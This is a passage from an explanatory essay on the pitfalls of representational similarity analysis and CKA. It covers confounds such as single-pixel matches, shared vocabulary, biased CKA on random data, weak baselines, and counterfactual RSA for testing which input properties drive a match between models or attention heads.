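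The same manipulation worked with brain data, recorded from a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. As before, the researchers used the recordings to decide where to put the small patches. A network that relied on these patches matched the recordings as closely as a network trained on natural images did.

Dujmović and colleagues' last experiment addressed whether this problem arises only when someone designs it. They placed the pixels according to ordinary categories instead of recorded activity. For instance, pixels for animate things were near one another, and pixels for faces were closer to one another than to pixels for bodies. The pixel-trained networks again matched human brain data as well as a network trained on natural images did, and random placement lowered the score. Many visual properties could follow the same hierarchy, since cats and dogs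 resemble each other more in shape, colour and texture than either resembles an aeroplane.

The researchers conclude that such false matches are both possible and probable. Their experiments are better evidence that false matches are possible than that they are probable. A single pixel can produce a match as good as the published ones, but the experiments don't show that any published match has a similar cause.

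### Words that give away the task

In a study of language models, vocabulary could mislead in the way that pixel similarity can in a study of vision. Past-tense prompts consist mostly of verbs, plural prompts of nouns, and antonym prompts largely of adjectives. A head that encoded only the part of speech of the words in a prompt would therefore separate these three tasks. Presenting each task in several formats wouldn't fix this, because a past-tense prompt contains verbs whether it is open-ended or multiple choice.

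A better design gives several tasks the same input words. The correct output for "dog" could be "dogs", "chien" or "animal", depending on whether the task is plural, translation or category. If the worked examples also share their input words across tasks, part of speech can no longer identify the task. The tasks still differ in their output words and in the relation between input and output, which the task hypothesis is meant to capture.

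Another control keeps the words but shuffles the pairs to remove the relation, so "hot → cold, big → small" becomes "hot → small, big → cold". If a head groups the shuffled prompts by their original task as strongly as the intact ones, the words probably explain its score. If the score falls, it depends at least partly on how the words are paired.

Neither design can rule out a property the researcher hasn't thought of, and neither can partial correlation. Using the same words in every task also limits the experiment to tasks that can share them. Few words have both a plural and a past tense, and those that do, such as "walk", are ambiguous.

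### What defenders of RSA reply

Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, and Kriegeskorte and Wei, had already pointed out that two systems can share a geometry while distributing it differently over their neurons. According to Dujmović and colleagues, the earlier researchers consider this loss of detail useful, because a later stage that reads the whole population can use the geometry regardless of what each neuron does. The link between similarity measures and linear readouts supports this view, since distances constrain what such a readout can extract.

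Dujmović and colleagues accept this point about neurons but object that RSA also discards information about which properties of the input produced the geometry. A researcher who wants to know whether a system recognises objects by shape or by surface gloss needs that information.

A more radical defence is that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations in the same system. On this view, two systems with the same distances between representations represent the inputs in the same way by definition, even if one relies on a single pixel. A defender can then accept the objection as a point about mechanism. But this view doesn't explain why the same two systems should count as alike on one set of inputs and unlike on another.

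Dujmović and colleagues still recommend using RSA to compare recorded activity with matrices built from explicit hypotheses. They say the problem arises when both matrices come from complex systems. Most tests of a circuit's heads already use a hypothesis matrix, so one side of the comparison has a known meaning. But the head is still a complex system, and its outputs could depend on vocabulary or answer type instead of the task. An explicit matrix doesn't rule out these explanations, but it makes them easier to list and test.

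### The same distances from different units

Two networks that respond to the same properties can still divide the work differently. Bertram and colleagues measured this difference directly in their networks for recognising handwritten digits. RSA and CKA had failed to distinguish the ordinary networks from those with digit-specialist units.

Bertram and colleagues compared units by their responses across all inputs, whereas RSA compares inputs. In their analysis, two units are close if they respond to the same digits. They then measured how well the arrangement of units in one network could match the arrangement in another, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Two ordinary networks scored 0.958, but an ordinary and a specialised network scored 0.502.

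They also found that a small part of a population can reproduce the similarities of the whole. In recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, RSA and CKA scores stayed near their maximum with about 5% of the neurons, even when the researchers chose them at random. The scores stayed high whether a subset covered the full range of response types or came from a few groups of similar neurons. But in one set of cortical recordings, the accuracy of a simple classifier fell from 0.80 to 0.20 when the subset came from a few groups.

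A close match between a full model and a small circuit wouldn't show that the circuit contains every part that matters, because many different subsets of the model might match just as well.

Comparing units makes little sense in a transformer's residual stream, where the coordinates are partly arbitrary. It makes more sense for neurons inside MLP blocks, where the nonlinearity gives each unit a fixed identity. Bertram and colleagues don't claim that comparing units identifies causal circuits in either case.

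Comparing whole layers can also hide differences between heads. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.875 between language models in the layers before they reach a decision and 0.274 in the layers after. But those scores don't reflect how much each model depends on individual heads. Intervening on the most influential head changed up to 43% to 63% of answers in models with ordinary attention, compared with 20% in models where several heads share their keys and values.

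### Similarity between models that fail

If a similarity score reflects a shared solution to a task, it should fall when the models can't do the task. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, a paper from ICML 2026, compared small transformers with two kinds of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs, which process a sequence one step at a time. The researchers trained two-layer versions of each from eight random starting points on five artificial tasks, including modular arithmetic, matching brackets and retrieving stored items.

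The recurrent networks performed much better than the transformers, and their representations were more similar to each other than to the transformers'. On a task with nested brackets, a normalised measure of similarity was 0.90 between the recurrent networks and 0.55 to 0.68 between them and the transformers. But CKA between architectures remained moderate even when every model performed near chance, and that similarity can't have come from a shared solution to a task the models hadn't learned. The paper suggests shared heuristics or the structure of the data as possible causes.

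Standard CKA can also be high when two sets of activations have nothing in common. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that independent random data can push it to its maximum, depending on the number of inputs and features. For independent normally distributed activations with p entries each on n prompts, a rough calculation gives

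expected CKA ≈ p / (p + n)

With 768 entries per activation and 200 prompts, CKA gives a score of about 0.79 even for unrelated activations. The high value comes mostly from the diagonals of the two similarity tables, where each activation is multiplied by itself. In a space with many dimensions, these products are much larger than the others, so any two tables look alike. A debiased version of CKA corrects for this, and RSA avoids it by leaving out the diagonal.

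Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, used ordinary RSA to compare 16 language models, including versions of BERT, GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. Even on shuffled lists of made-up words, which have neither meaning nor sentence structure, the average score between two models was 0.31. Real words in shuffled order scored 0.38, and sentences with a single made-up word scored about 0.48. Most of the agreement on normal text might therefore not depend on meaning or sentence structure, perhaps because the models respond to spelling or length in similar ways.

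A broad match can also hide disagreement about similar inputs. When Wu and Khosla weighted the score towards each sentence's nearest neighbours, it fell from about 0.53 to about 0.10. Similarly, a head that separated translation from six other tasks, but didn't distinguish the six from one another, would still score about 0.17 on a hypothesis that treats all seven as different. Scoring each pair of tasks separately would show which pairs produced the score.

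### Choosing a baseline that fails

An untrained model is the simplest baseline. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* found that image networks trained on two different datasets developed similar representations, which differed from those of untrained networks.

A model with random weights is too weak a control for many claims about language. It can group prompts that share tokens, but it has no information that "hot" and "big" are both adjectives. A trained head that had learned only parts of speech would easily score higher, and a researcher might mistake the higher score for evidence that the head organises information by task.

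A trained model that fails the task, which could be a smaller model or an early checkpoint of the successful one, is a stricter baseline because it has learned general information about words. If its heads score as high as the successful model's, the structure isn't enough to explain success. Heads have no natural counterparts in a smaller model, though, so an earlier checkpoint or the shuffled prompts described above would allow a more direct comparison.

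A failing model might identify the task correctly and then fail to find the answer, so an equal score doesn't prove the structure is irrelevant. Opiełka and colleagues found concept vectors that represented the right concept on prompts the model got wrong. The comparison is more informative if researchers know which step failed.

### Changing one property of the input

Wu and Khosla also introduced counterfactual RSA, which tests which properties of the inputs support a match. The method keeps one model's inputs intact and changes some of the other's. Let g be a change, such as swapping the subject and object of a sentence. For the second model, the researchers measured the distance between each intact sentence and every altered one:

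d(i, j) = distance between the activations for x_i and g(x_j)

They correlated these distances with the first model's ordinary distances between x_i and x_j, excluding pairs where i = j. If the score falls, the agreement between the models depends on something that g changed.

Wu and Khosla tested four kinds of change, with 750 pairs of sentences for each. Changes in logical scope, such as turning "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" into "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel", lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping roles, such as turning "The president advised the doctor" into "The doctor advised the president", made almost no difference, and neither did rearranging clauses or reversing the order of two sentences. They conclude that the models' agreement on those inputs depends largely on shared words.

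The comparison is slightly uneven because the first change replaces a word, while the swap keeps every word. The researchers argue that vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, since the effect of logical scope grew through the middle layers. They also averaged each model's activations over every token in a sentence, which could make a change of roles harder to detect. The averages still reflected word order, however. In a related test, scrambling the words in one model's sentences lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.22, while paraphrasing them lowered it only to 0.44.

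Wu and Khosla compared whole layers of different models, but a researcher could adapt the method to a single head by replacing the first model with a hypothesis matrix. Suppose the subject and the nearer noun in an agreement experiment are always both singular or both plural, so a head can get the same score by tracking either one. The researcher then changes only the subject in one prompt of each pair, for example from "The doctors by the cars" to "The doctor by the cars", but keeps the original labels. The table shows the predicted scores for a large set of prompts.

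| What the head follows | Original prompts | Subject changed in one prompt of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Number of the subject | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| Number of the nearer noun | 0.87 | 0.87 |

For the first head, changing the subject swaps every match and mismatch, so the score reverses. The second head doesn't respond to the change. The altered prompts can separate two hypotheses that made identical predictions on the original set because they include the combinations of subject and nearer noun that the original set lacked.

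The result depends on how well the researcher can change one property without changing others. Replacing "doctors" with "doctor" changes the word and its tokens as well as its number. Using several nouns for each number would help, but in other tasks it may be impossible to change one property alone. Wu and Khosla accept that their changes may alter several properties at once, so they can show that a match is sensitive to a change, but not which property caused it. The method also changes only the inputs, so it can't show whether later components use the head's output.
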